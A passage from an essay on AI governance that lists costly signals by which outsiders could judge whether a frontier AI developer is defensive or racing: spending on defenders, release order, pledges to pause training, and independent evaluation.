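A frontier model looks the same whatever its purpose, so outsiders have to judge a developer by its behaviour. Some behaviour is more informative because a developer that only wanted to win the race would have to give up a lot to engage in it.

- Resources spent. A defensive developer would pay for repair and installation as well as for finding flaws. Donations and staff time count for more than credits for the company's own model. Jervis notes that when rivals can't learn much from the type of weapon, they can learn something from the amount a state spends, although a frightened state also spends heavily.
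- Release order. Defenders would get a new model before the public does, and before the company uses it to build the next one. A company that spends three months speeding up its own research before supplying any hospitals is using its lead to extend its lead. Early access for defenders is otherwise weak evidence, because it costs little and makes good publicity.
- Willingness to stop once defenders have what they need. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so what did it want more weapons for? An AI company could answer the same question in advance. It could promise not to train a stronger model until developers had repaired, for example, 80% of the serious flaws that its current model had reported. This is the most informative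 sign, because a company in a race could hardly afford to keep such a promise.
- Outside checks. Independent evaluators would see training plans and budgets as well as finished models, and could publish their findings without the company's approval. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. What evaluators publish matters too. In the race model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, so a report on a company's precautions would do more good than a report on how far ahead it is.
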